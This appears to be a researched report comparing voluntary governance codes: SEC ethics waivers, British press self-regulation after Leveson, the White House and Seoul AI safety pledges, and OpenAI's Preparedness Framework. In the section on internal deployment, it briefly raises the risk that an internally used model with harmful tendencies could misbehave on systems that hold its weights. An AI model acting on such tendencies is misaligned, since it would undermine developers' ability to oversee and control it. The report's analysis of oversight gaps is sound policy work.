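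In *Placebo Statutes?*, a reply to the study, law professor Donald Langevoort (2010) separates two explanations for the failure. Company lawyers may be ignoring the letter or spirit of the rule, or the SEC may have written it too obscurely. If the lawyers are to blame, the SEC could start punishing companies. If the drafting is to blame, it could write a clearer rule, as Mori recommends in *A Proposal to Revise the SEC Instructions for Reporting Waivers*. Neither remedy would reach a company that had removed the relevant prohibition from its code.

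In a later study, *A thematic analysis of code of ethics disclosures*, Cullinan, Holowczak and colleagues analysed the topics of all the notices of code changes and waivers that companies filed with the SEC on the standard form from 2004 to 2020. Earlier studies had used fewer than 50 notices. The data cannot show how many waivers companies never disclosed or disclosed only on a website.

Rodrigues and Stegemoller proposed replacing the waiver rule with a requirement that companies immediately disclose any deal with their chief executive, finance chief or chief accounting officer, whatever their codes allowed. A company would then gain nothing by loosening its code. But Enron's history gives reason to doubt that publicity is enough. Enron told investors, in footnotes to its accounts, that it did business with partnerships that one of its senior officers managed. The Senate subcommittee found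 the footnote for 2000 nearly unintelligible, and Powers and Troubh noted that analysts and investors generally ignored Fastow's two roles while share prices were rising. Investors paid attention on 16 October 2001, when Enron announced a loss of $544 million on its dealings with LJM2, and the company was bankrupt less than seven weeks later.

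## British newspapers: the publisher that left and the position of owners

Richard Desmond's British publishing company, Northern & Shell, published the *Daily Express*, the *Daily Star* and *OK!* magazine. In January 2011 it stopped paying into the newspapers' self-regulatory body, the Press Complaints Commission (PCC). The PCC then had no authority over any of these titles, so the industry's code no longer bound them.

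### A code that editors wrote

Newspapers set up the PCC in 1991, after an official committee recommended giving them 18 months to show that self-regulation could work. The fullest account of how it operated comes from the public inquiry led by the judge Sir Brian Leveson, which reported in November 2012. According to its *Self-Regulation of the Press*, a separate industry body, PressBoF, funded the PCC through a levy. National newspapers paid 54% of it, regional papers 39% and magazines 7%, but each company's share was secret. PressBoF also chose the PCC's chair, and the PCC's members had to promise not to change its constitution without PressBoF's permission.

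Most of those members came from outside the press, and the editors among them left the room when the PCC discussed their own papers. But a committee of serving editors and executives wrote the Editors' Code of Practice, which covered matters such as accuracy, privacy and harassment. One of the committee's chairmen was Les Hinton, who ran News International, the publisher of *The Sun* and the *News of the World*.

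The code made editors and publishers responsible for applying it to everything they printed, and for seeing that their staff and outside contributors observed it. It set no separate duties for the publisher's owner. If a paper broke the code, the PCC could negotiate a remedy or publish a critical ruling, which the paper was supposed to print. It could also send the editor a letter of admonishment, ask what the paper had done to prevent a repeat, or refer the editor to the publisher, though referral was useless if the publisher was at fault. The PCC could not fine anyone, demand documents or enforce a ruling that a paper ignored.

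Leveson found no evidence that the PCC's penalties had a long-term effect on papers that broke the code. Sir Christopher Meyer, who chaired the PCC from 2003 to 2009, insisted that editors hated having to print criticism they couldn't reword, which may well be true.

### Northern & Shell stops paying

Desmond's company had already stopped supporting the system once, and in 2009 Meyer wrote to persuade him to stay. The letter, quoted in the Leveson Inquiry's *The Press Complaints Commission and Its Effectiveness*, put the subscription at about £167,000 a year and argued that legal fees outside the system would cost Desmond much more. Meyer also pointed out that the system kept the government from legislating. He presented membership as a kind of insurance, which a company could reasonably cancel if it thought the price too high.

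In November 2010 Northern & Shell gave notice that it would "withdraw from the PCC" on 1 January, according to a letter to Desmond from PressBoF (2010). On 11 January PressBoF (2011) announced that it had excluded the company's titles. The company had asked to leave, so excluding it did not punish it for refusing to pay. The exclusion released it from the industry's code.

The company gave several reasons for leaving. It told the PCC that the reason was money (Slattery, 2011, *pcc budget not hit by northern shell*). A year later Desmond and his editorial director, Paul Ashford, told Leveson that they had lost confidence in the PCC's independence, and Ashford called the PCC a club. Peter Hill, a former editor of the *Express*, complained that the PCC no longer kept complainants out of court. Meyer had publicly criticised Hill over the paper's coverage of Madeleine McCann, a British child who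 disappeared in Portugal in 2007. Leveson suspected some special pleading and personal acrimony, and did not decide whether the PCC was a club.

The immediate effect on the papers may have been small. The editor of the *Star* said her staff still followed the code, and within weeks the *Express* corrected a false claim about benefits, according to *Express corrects claim on Incapacity Benefit* (2011) by the fact-checking charity Full Fact. But anyone who couldn't get a correction from the paper now had to sue. The PCC could still say that it covered about 90% of the press, but not that it covered every major newspaper group. Its next chair, Lord Hunt, accepted that a new system would lack credibility if a "big fish" like Northern & Shell escaped it.

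A publisher's threat to leave can matter even if it stays. Baroness Buscombe, who chaired the PCC from 2009 to 2011, testified that three editors had threatened to pull out after rulings against them, and she named the *Daily Mirror* and the *Financial Times* among the papers concerned. The editors questioned her account. The Leveson Inquiry thought the PCC's leaders must have had such threats in mind, since they were committed to preserving the system and knew that losing a large group could wreck it. If Joan Oakes threatened to take Brindle out of the heater makers' association, it would matter only if the association needed Brindle. A large company can do similar damage by never joining, as Meta did when it refused to sign the European Union's code for AI models.

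### Two inquiries into phone hacking

The *News of the World*, unlike the *Express*, was still a member of the PCC when the PCC failed to discover what the paper's journalists were doing. In January 2007 a court jailed its royal editor, Clive Goodman, and a private investigator, Glenn Mulcaire, for listening to other people's voicemail. The paper's editor, Andy Coulson, resigned.

The PCC sent its questions to the new editor, Colin Myler, who had been working in New York. He replied that the hacking involved "one journalist" in the paper's 163 years. The PCC did not question Coulson, explaining that he was "no longer answerable" to it after his resignation because its authority covered only journalists at subscribing publications. Leveson rejected this explanation. The PCC had earlier questioned two *Daily Mirror* journalists after the paper sacked them, and its own Charter Commissioner,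 who reviewed its handling of complaints, had recommended interviewing Coulson. The PCC could not have forced him to answer, but it could have asked him and reported any refusal.

Its report in May 2007 found no evidence that anyone else at the paper was involved. In November Meyer told PressBoF's chairman that the report had gone down well, "effectively killing the case as an issue" among politicians and officials.

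In July 2009 *The Guardian* reported that the publisher of the *News of the World* had paid large sums to settle hacking claims quietly. By then there was also an email, marked "for Neville", containing a transcript of hacked messages, which suggested that another journalist was involved. The PCC put questions to Myler twice but did not ask the *News of the World* for documents. It accepted that hacking had gone no further than Goodman and Mulcaire, partly because senior police officers were saying much the same. It also said that *The Guardian*'s stories "did not quite live up to the dramatic billing they were initially given". Alan Rusbridger, *The Guardian*'s editor, resigned from the committee that wrote the code.

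In July 2011 *The Guardian* reported that the *News of the World* had hacked the phone of Milly Dowler, a murdered schoolgirl. The PCC withdrew its 2009 report, and the prime minister, David Cameron, declared that the PCC had failed. Cameron had earlier hired Coulson as his communications chief, and told Leveson that he had relied partly on the PCC's reports when he did. In 2014 a jury convicted Coulson of conspiring to hack phones, and he went to prison.

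Full membership would therefore not have been enough to make the system work. Even when the PCC had authority over a paper, it could not compel evidence and was reluctant to ask for it. Buscombe said she felt pressure to investigate in 2009 because no other regulator was going to. But an inquiry without the means to find the truth did more harm than no inquiry, because it gave politicians a reason to stop asking.

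### Owners

Leveson found that a newspaper owner could have great influence without giving orders. Rupert Murdoch, whose company owned *The Sun* and the *News of the World*, accepted that *The Sun* broadly reflected his view of the world. The Leveson Inquiry's *Conclusions and Recommendations* explains that his editors could work out what he wanted "without having to ask". Politicians could too. Leveson found no proof that Murdoch had an express deal with any of them, and noted that some governments had passed laws he disliked. But no government had dealt with press regulation or the concentration of newspaper ownership.

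Other owners said they left such matters to their editors. Desmond testified that Hill had moved the *Express* from Labour to the Conservatives even though Desmond liked Tony Blair and felt bad about the change. There is contrary evidence about his papers' business coverage. The Select Committee on Communications' *First Report*, from a House of Lords inquiry a few years earlier, cites an article by David Hellier, a former *Express* business correspondent, that gives many examples of Desmond asking journalists to drop stories.

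The code could not have settled who was right. The PCC considered complaints about unfair treatment and invasions of privacy, either in what papers published or in how they obtained it. If an owner has a story dropped, there is no article to complain about, and readers who never saw the story don't know they have a complaint. It is even harder to catch an owner who makes his wishes known without giving instructions.

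Leveson did not try to close this gap. He invited owners to set the tone in their companies and support a new system, but he gave specific duties only to editors, who had to accept personal responsibility for every word in their papers and for how their journalists gathered information. He left owners without such duties partly on principle, because a free press means that anyone with the money may own a newspaper. The criminal investigations also kept him from examining how far Murdoch was responsible for what happened at the *News of the World*. The inquiry's second part would have examined management failures at News International and other publishers, but the government cancelled it in 2018.

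### Leveson's remedy for exit

Leveson was much firmer on membership. He called the lack of universal membership a "fundamental weakness", and the Leveson Inquiry's *Criteria for a Regulatory Solution* rules out any system that lets a major national group stay outside "without consequences". Almost every witness agreed, including the owners of the *Daily Mail* and *The Independent*, but few could say how to achieve universal membership. Aidan Barclay, chairman of the *Telegraph*'s publisher, wanted everybody included but said, "I don't understand how we solve the problem."

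Leveson proposed to keep membership voluntary but make it expensive to refuse. The Leveson Inquiry's *Conclusions and Recommendations for Future Regulation of the Press* recommends a regulator whose independent board would include no serving editors and have the final say over the code. The regulator could investigate on its own initiative and fine a publisher up to 1% of turnover, capped at £1 million. It would also offer cheap arbitration of legal claims against its members. A publisher that refused to join could have to pay its own legal costs even when it won in court, because it had denied the claimant a cheaper route. In an extreme case it might have to pay the claimant's costs as well.

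Leveson also wanted a law under which a recognition body would check that the regulator met these standards. He didn't recommend forcing anyone to join, but he said that if publishers refused to take part, the government should be ready to consider a regulator with legal powers over them.

### The argument from press freedom

Publishers argue against compulsion because newspapers exist partly to expose the people who write laws. If Parliament can decide which regulator a newspaper must obey, a government that dislikes its reporting has a means of punishing it, and a mild law can become a harsh one. Meyer called liberty and self-regulation "inextricably linked". Evgeny Lebedev, a co-owner of *The Independent*, warned of a "tyranny of consensus" if the press became too timid, and described a recent visit to Ethiopia, where journalists faced terrorism charges. He still thought everyone should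 belong to the new system and was willing to accept a legal backstop.

In October 2011 Paul Dacre, editor of the *Daily Mail*, urged Parliament to find a way "to compel all newspaper owners to fund and participate in self-regulation". He later withdrew his support for legislation but still wanted the code to cover every paper.

One reply is that the law already imposes duties on newspapers without controlling what they print. Kenneth Clarke, then a cabinet minister, pointed out that publishers have to register as companies and with the tax authorities. Broadcasters also follow a code from Ofcom, a regulator set up by statute. Leveson proposed keeping ministers and MPs off the press regulator's board and giving the regulator no power to stop publication. These safeguards address the fear of direct censorship, but a later Parliament could still change the law.

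The hacking scandal supports both sides. *The Guardian*'s reporting in 2009 was right, and the PCC disparaged it. The same mistake by a compulsory regulator with the power to fine would have been far more dangerous to good journalism. But the PCC made its mistake while relying on answers from the paper under suspicion, and press freedom does not require a regulator to work that way. Publishers can consistently oppose a legal duty to join a regulator while accepting an independent board and outsiders' control of the code.

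### IPSO and the Royal Charter

The publishers and the government each built a successor. Most large publishers set up the Independent Press Standards Organisation, or IPSO, in 2014, following a plan they had put to Leveson. Northern & Shell signed up. Under the plan, publishers would sign fixed-term contracts, so a company could no longer leave immediately after a ruling against it. Leveson had objected that nothing would keep the scheme going after the first five years, and that the industry would still control its funding and the code.

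The government used a Royal Charter, a formal grant by the Crown, to create the Press Recognition Panel in 2013. The panel checks whether a regulator that applies to it meets standards based on Leveson's. In 2016 it recognised Impress, whose members are mostly small and local publishers. IPSO has never applied. Large publishers objected that politicians had drafted the charter and that Parliament could amend it with a two-thirds vote. Many also distrusted Impress because most of its money came from the family charity of Max Mosley, who had won a privacy case against the *News of the World*.

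| | PCC | IPSO | Impress |
|---|---|---|---|
| What binds a publisher | Voluntary subscription | Contract | Contract |
| Who controls the code | Editors and executives | A committee with a majority of editors | The regulator's independent board |
| Largest fine | None | £1 million | £1 million |
| Who checks the regulator | Nobody outside the industry's system | Reviewers whom IPSO appoints | Press Recognition Panel |
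| National daily newspapers | Most, without the *Express* and *Star* from 2011 | Most | None |

Leveson had expected his rule on legal costs to bring publishers in. Parliament passed a version of it in 2013, but no government brought it into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2024. A publisher could therefore ignore the charter system without penalty, as Northern & Shell had ignored the PCC.

### Who is outside, and who has paid a fine

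In 2026 *The Guardian*, the *Financial Times*, *The Independent* and London's *Evening Standard* belonged to neither system and handled complaints themselves. In *Telegraph recorded most Editors' Code breaches in 2025* (2026), the journalists' trade publication Press Gazette lists them among the prominent publishers that regulate themselves. Unlike Desmond's papers in 2011, this group includes the paper that exposed the hacking scandal, *The Guardian*. But each paper can change its own arrangements at any time, and an outsider would find it hard to show that they are better than IPSO's.

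The *Express* has had a different owner since 2018 and is regulated by IPSO. In 2025 IPSO fully upheld three complaints against it, the most of any title. In 2026 IPSO found that the paper's website had misled readers by stating as fact that Misan Harriman, chairman of a London arts centre, had compared the rise of the political party Reform UK to that of the Nazis. The *Express* changed the headline and added a correction, according to Press Gazette's *Misan Harriman coverage*.

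As of March 2026, IPSO had never fined a publisher. The culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, complained of this at an editors' conference that month and said that IPSO upheld only 1% of complaints. Press Gazette's *Lisa Nandy 'really concerned' by lack of complaints upheld by IPSO* reports both her remarks and IPSO's reply that the 1% figure included complaints about publications it doesn't regulate and large numbers of complaints about a single issue. IPSO's committee had ruled on 115 complaints the previous year and upheld 53 (46%). IPSO did not dispute that it had never issued a fine, but said it worked with publishers early enough to make investigations and fines unnecessary.

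That may be true of many publishers, and some find IPSO demanding. In *Pushback as Culture Secretary criticises press regulator*, Mark Mansfield, who runs the Welsh news site Nation.Cymru, told Shipton that he did not consider it a light-touch regulator. But IPSO has not used its power to fine in more than 11 years, so that power is weak evidence that it would punish a large member, particularly one that could leave when its contract ended. Any fine would also fall on the company, and an owner or editor would pay nothing personally.

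Mortimer (2025) reported in *The British Press Has Been Given 'Virtual Impunity' for Bad Behaviour* that an independent watchdog had warned that year that the press had "virtual impunity". Nandy told the editors that the public urged her to act on media regulation perhaps more than on anything else, but that the government would "tread carefully and cautiously".

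## The White House and Seoul AI pledges, 2023–2024: who signed and which models count

In July 2023, seven AI developers agreed to eight commitments at the White House's request. In May 2024, sixteen companies made a second set of promises, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul. Most leading American developers joined without a long fight like the one over Britain's newspaper code. But the pledges let each company judge how dangerous its own models were and choose who on its staff could stop a release.

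### Which models the White House pledge covers

In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the companies promised to red-team new models for major public releases, which means having testers try to make a model do harm, and to publish a report on each significant release. They also promised to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model. The other commitments cover sharing information about risks, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-generated images and sound, researching harms to society, and building AI for problems such as climate change and disease.

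A scope clause limits the promises about particular models to new models that are stronger overall than "the current most advanced model produced by the company". This excludes every model a company had already released and any new model slightly weaker overall than its best, even one unusually good at chemistry. The text does not explain how to measure overall strength.

The limit is defensible because a model weaker than one the company has already tested is less likely to bring new dangers, and testing every small variant would take up scarce experts' time. But developers can make an old model considerably more capable by giving it tools or training it further, which the clause doesn't address.

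*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) traces a change in which models the pledge covered. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", which it said included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company behind the leaders could have released new models for years without any of them counting. When eight more companies signed that September, the White House changed the threshold to each company's own best model, so the pledge also applied to companies behind the leaders.

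The September wording opened a different gap. The July text compared a new model with models that companies had released, while the September text compares it with the best model the company has "produced". Read literally, a developer that keeps its strongest model for its own staff can sell the public any weaker model without triggering the pledge.

The companies also "intend" the pledge to remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force. The text does not specify whose regulations count or who decides whether they are similar enough. President Biden's executive order on AI, which might have led to such rules, was soon repealed, but Wang and colleagues note that the repeal did not undo the companies' commitments. California and the European Union have since passed laws that overlap with parts of the pledge, so a company could argue that those parts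 have lapsed.

Apart from a general promise to empower trust and safety teams, the text comes closest to regulating individuals when it deals with ordinary staff. Companies must limit access to model weights to staff whose jobs require it, and run a programme to detect insider threats. The text gives no duties to chief executives or boards, and gives no one the job of checking compliance.

### What the Seoul pledge asks for

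The Seoul commitments, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), are more demanding. Each company's main commitment was to publish a safety framework describing how it tests for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. The framework was due before the next AI summit, in France in February 2025. Each company had to set thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, check how close its models were to them, and explain its safeguards. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

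That promise goes well beyond the White House text. But each company sets its own threshold, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judges whether its model has crossed it.

Under the accountability paragraph, companies will adhere to their commitments through steps that include developing "internal accountability and governance frameworks" and assigning roles, responsibilities and enough resources. It doesn't specify which roles, so a company could comply by giving its board a veto over every release or by leaving every release to the chief executive. Another paragraph requires companies to explain "how, if at all" outsiders help to assess their models and their compliance. A company could meet this requirement by reporting that no outsiders do.

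The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), said the Seoul agreement committed companies to "accountable governance structures". A forum post at the time, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, assessed, paragraph by paragraph, which companies already complied. It called the accountability paragraph "too meta to evaluate" and found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had done anything about thresholds.

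The Seoul pledge covers only "frontier AI", which it defines as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. This definition resembles the White House wording of July 2023 and has the same weakness, since a company can decide that its models aren't capable enough to count. Companies may also change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish the changes and their reasons.

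### Who signed and who published

| | White House pledge | Seoul pledge |
|---|---|---|
| First signatories | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu |
| Signed later | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI (September 2023); Apple (July 2024) | 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia |
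| Well-known developers that did not sign | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI | Alibaba, Apple, DeepSeek |

The UK government added names to the Seoul list on 7 February 2025, just before the French summit, according to the log on its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, updated December 2025), by METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, counts twenty signatories in all and twelve published frameworks.

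METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing by then: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The pledge set no penalty for missing the deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, covered two of the six. It found that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline.

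The Seoul pledge probably led some companies to write safety frameworks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four in September 2024, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the start-up Magic. Eight more companies published theirs over the next fifteen months. Some may have been preparing for regulation instead, but the pledge's public deadline is a plausible reason for so many to act.

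DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, never signed the Seoul pledge, according to a table from the Future of Life Institute. They and Z.ai did sign a Chinese pledge that asks each company to "designate a leader responsible for AI security and safety". The Chinese text is more specific than Seoul's on this one point, but none of the three companies has published a framework that shows how much power the leader has.

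### Scoring the White House pledge

Wang and colleagues turned the White House text into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately answered the questions for each of the 16 signatories, using what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 52%, according to the published abstract by Wang and colleagues. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30, or 83%, and Apple scored lowest, with 13%. The top six places went to the companies that then made up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers. Companies did worst at protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored nothing. A passage in one version of the paper gives that average as 22.9%, but that can't be right. The other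 five companies got at most two points each on the three questions about weights, so the average could not exceed 21%.

A zero meant that the researchers had found no public evidence, so a company may have had good security that it did not disclose. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Companies have the strongest case for secrecy about model weights, since a detailed description of their security would help a thief. Still, for each of the three questions about weights, at least one company had disclosed enough to earn the point, so complete secrecy was not necessary.

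High scores can mislead too. The average for marking AI-generated images and sound was 92%, partly because companies that made no image or sound models got full marks. Meta earned a point for protecting children through its work with two charities, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. A low score does not prove that a company broke its pledge, because the study scored each company's flagship model regardless of whether the scope clause covered it. Some companies that largely don't develop models also lost points for failing to protect model weights.

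The scores also don't measure whether the pledge changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that followed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already fitted the first group's business better, which would mean the White House had gathered companies that were already doing much of this. They recommend that future pledges require companies to report, perhaps six months after signing, what they did for each commitment and whether it was new.

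### Governance in twelve frameworks

The Seoul pledge is easier to examine because it produced written safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0%, if the framework didn't mention the subject, to 100%. In the study's 2026 revision, overall scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

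| Company | Overall score | Governance score | Institute's grade for framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | Not graded |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | D |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | Not graded |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | Not graded |
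| Naver | 10% | 18% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | Not graded |

In some cases, the percentages and the grades cover different documents. The revised study still rates Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026. Meta replaced its framework in April 2026. Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, a nonprofit, and disclose that it helped G42 write its framework.

The governance criteria cover who decides, who can object and who checks. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% on setting out how they would decide whether a model could go ahead, the best result in this part of the study. But company executives typically made the final decision. Eight companies scored zero for having a senior officer dedicated to risk, and seven scored zero for internal audit. Only OpenAI and Naver had a well-defined role for a board committee. No company promised to let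 outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

The newness of the technology doesn't excuse these gaps. Measuring how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon may require methods that nobody has invented, but banks and nuclear operators have had audit departments and risk committees for decades. A company that copied the best governance provision any of the twelve had written on each point would have scored 75%, against a median of 20%. Some of the strongest provisions came from companies such as G42 and Naver, whose models were not the most advanced. Stelling and colleagues suggest that those companies might promise more because they are under less pressure to follow through.

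Low scores do not necessarily mean bad practice, because the study rated only what the frameworks contained, and a careful company might write little down. A company can also write detailed commitments and ignore them. xAI, for example, released its model Grok 4 without the report on test results that it had promised in its framework. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because no standard audit exists.

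Stelling and colleagues also describe a defence of vague frameworks. On this view, a framework is a working document that helps a company learn, and firm commitments made too early could distort its judgement of the risks. This is a fair argument for leaving technical thresholds loose, but a much weaker one for leaving out who makes the decision, since the company already knows that.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

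The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index looked at who can stop a release. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, and seven outside experts graded it. The Institute isn't neutral about AI development, and one of the index's 37 indicators gives companies credit for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. But anyone can check the index's descriptions of the frameworks against the public documents they are based on.

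Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, became less specific about who makes decisions under its safety framework. Version 2.0 named three councils within DeepMind and Google that might review decisions. Stelling and colleagues found that version 3.0, published in September 2025, replaced them with an "appropriate governance function" and gave no reason. The Institute reviewed version 3.1, from April 2026, and found no senior risk officer, no named board committee and no audit. It could not tell which body, if any, could halt a release without the agreement of DeepMind's leaders. The councils may still meet, because the framework is meant to complement Google's other safety practices. But the Seoul text requires companies to publish their reasons when they change their approach, and outsiders can't tell whether DeepMind reorganised its oversight or only stopped describing it.

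Meta's April 2026 framework is clearer about who is responsible. It puts the chief AI officer in charge of all testing and safeguards and requires that officer's approval before Meta releases a model. A director of alignment and risk runs the assessments. This arrangement is weak because the chief AI officer supervises the director and is among those who receive staff reports that Meta has broken the framework. The board oversees compliance, but the framework gives it no stated power over releases. Even a stronger board would be a limited check on Mark Zuckerberg, who can replace its members.

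xAI's framework, last updated in August 2025, doesn't identify who decides on a release. It gives named staff responsibility for particular risks but sets up no body to oversee them. It also allows that the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks that a test has revealed, so a bad result need not stop anything. An earlier draft had contained specific thresholds, which the final version dropped. In between, xAI released Grok 4, whose hacking abilities exceeded the draft's limits. Other commitments also became weaker between the two versions. The draft promised outside testing of safeguards and immediate notice to law enforcement in some cases, and the final text only permits xAI to do such things.

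At OpenAI and Anthropic, too, top executives make most of the final decisions, though both frameworks give their boards some part.

The Institute found a broader retreat from the Seoul promise not to proceed if safeguards fail. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause on their own, it concluded, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. The Frontier Model Forum has argued that a fixed threshold could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals carried on with fewer safeguards. This is a serious objection, since a pause might only hand the lead to a less careful developer. But the Seoul text contains no exception for rivals, and the companies already had rivals when they signed it. If each company judges its own risk by what the others do, one company's lower standards also loosen the limits on the rest.

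### Models that stay inside the company

The White House pledge mostly leaves out internal deployment, a developer's own use of its models, because it ties red-teaming and public reports to public releases. Its rules on weights cover unreleased models, but they are meant to prevent theft and don't restrict how the company's staff use the models.

The Seoul text comes closer to covering internal use. It commits companies to assessing risks across a model's life, including before deployment, but doesn't state whether giving a model to staff counts as deployment. The 2024 forum post called it regrettable that the commitments contained nothing specific on internal use, since much of the danger might come from companies using AI to develop more AI. If a model has harmful tendencies, or staff trust it too much, discovering this on the developer's own systems is risky because they hold the model's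 weights and the means of training its successor.

Newer frameworks address internal use more directly. OpenAI's requires safeguards during development for the most dangerous class of model, whatever the company's release plans. Google DeepMind has added internal deployment to its framework. Meta's now provides for regular assessments of whether its internal use of models could cause a catastrophe, and for summaries to the authorities "as appropriate". Laws have also started to require this, and California's makes large developers cover internal use in their frameworks.

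The new provisions have large gaps. A model's ability to speed up AI research is one sign that it is becoming dangerous to use internally. Google DeepMind once set its threshold for this ability at a substantial acceleration, such as a doubling, of the 2020–2024 pace. Version 3.0 of its safety framework requires only a substantial acceleration from "historical rates", which is harder for an outsider to check. xAI had published no test results on this ability when the Institute's experts reviewed the company.

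Timing is a problem even when companies do test. OpenAI was the only company to tell the Institute how outside testing related to internal use, and it disclosed that outside evaluators had finished only after a period of broad use by its staff. The disclosure made OpenAI look worse than companies that disclosed nothing. The Institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks before broad internal use. The order OpenAI followed would have been hard to call a breach of either the 2023 or the 2024 pledges.

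### Military customers

Neither pledge mentions selling models to armed forces. The White House text refers to national security only as something AI might threaten, for example by helping people make biological weapons. The published frameworks took the same approach. METR's December 2025 comparison lists the threats each of the twelve covers, including weapons-making, hacking, manipulation and loss of control. Anthropic's policy counted help to some state weapons programmes as a danger, but none of the twelve listed a company's own decision to supply a military as one.

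The companies had set separate rules on military use, which each could change alone. According to the Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military applications but gradually reversed their bans between 2024 and 2026. xAI and Mistral were already seeking defence work. xAI has committed to military projects "without ideological constraints", while Mistral disclaims responsibility for how its customers use its systems. American officials accuse DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba of supporting China's military. Z.ai and Alibaba deny this.

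The Institute added military use to its index only in 2026, and it grades it under current harms instead of safety frameworks. Some companies do limit military use. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. But when journalists asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

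## OpenAI: an advisory group recommends and the chief executive decides

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is more explicit than Google DeepMind about who decides whether to release a dangerous model. Its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), gives "OpenAI Leadership" the final decision on whether to release a model and whether to accept any risk that remains after OpenAI has added safeguards. An appendix defines "OpenAI Leadership" as "the CEO or a person designated by them". A group of internal experts advises the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the board can overrule him.

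### From test results to a decision

The framework covers severe harm, defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. It tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Each ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by giving a novice real help in making a known biological weapon, and Critical if it creates a danger with no precedent. For hacking, Critical includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

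When OpenAI wants to release a new model, staff first run automated tests on a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can determine whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials by outsiders. If the model reaches the High threshold, staff write a second report on safeguards. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence or proposes tighter conditions, and Altman or his delegate approves or rejects its advice.

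OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI announces the change, judges that the overall risk won't meaningfully rise and stays more protective than the rival.

The advisory group depends on the person it advises. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has the final word within the group. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, so that the group cannot "filibuster". A rule against endless delay makes sense, but this one sets no deadline and doesn't require an emergency, so Altman could use it at any time. The framework already has a separate fast-track procedure for emergencies.

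The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision "where necessary". But the framework doesn't require Altman to tell the committee when he rejects the group's advice.

### The text in force

OpenAI last updated the framework on 15 April 2025 and promised to review it at least once a year. It announced in August 2026 that it would revise the text, but it does not appear to have published a later version by early December. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company, pointed out in September that the framework still described the company's old structure.

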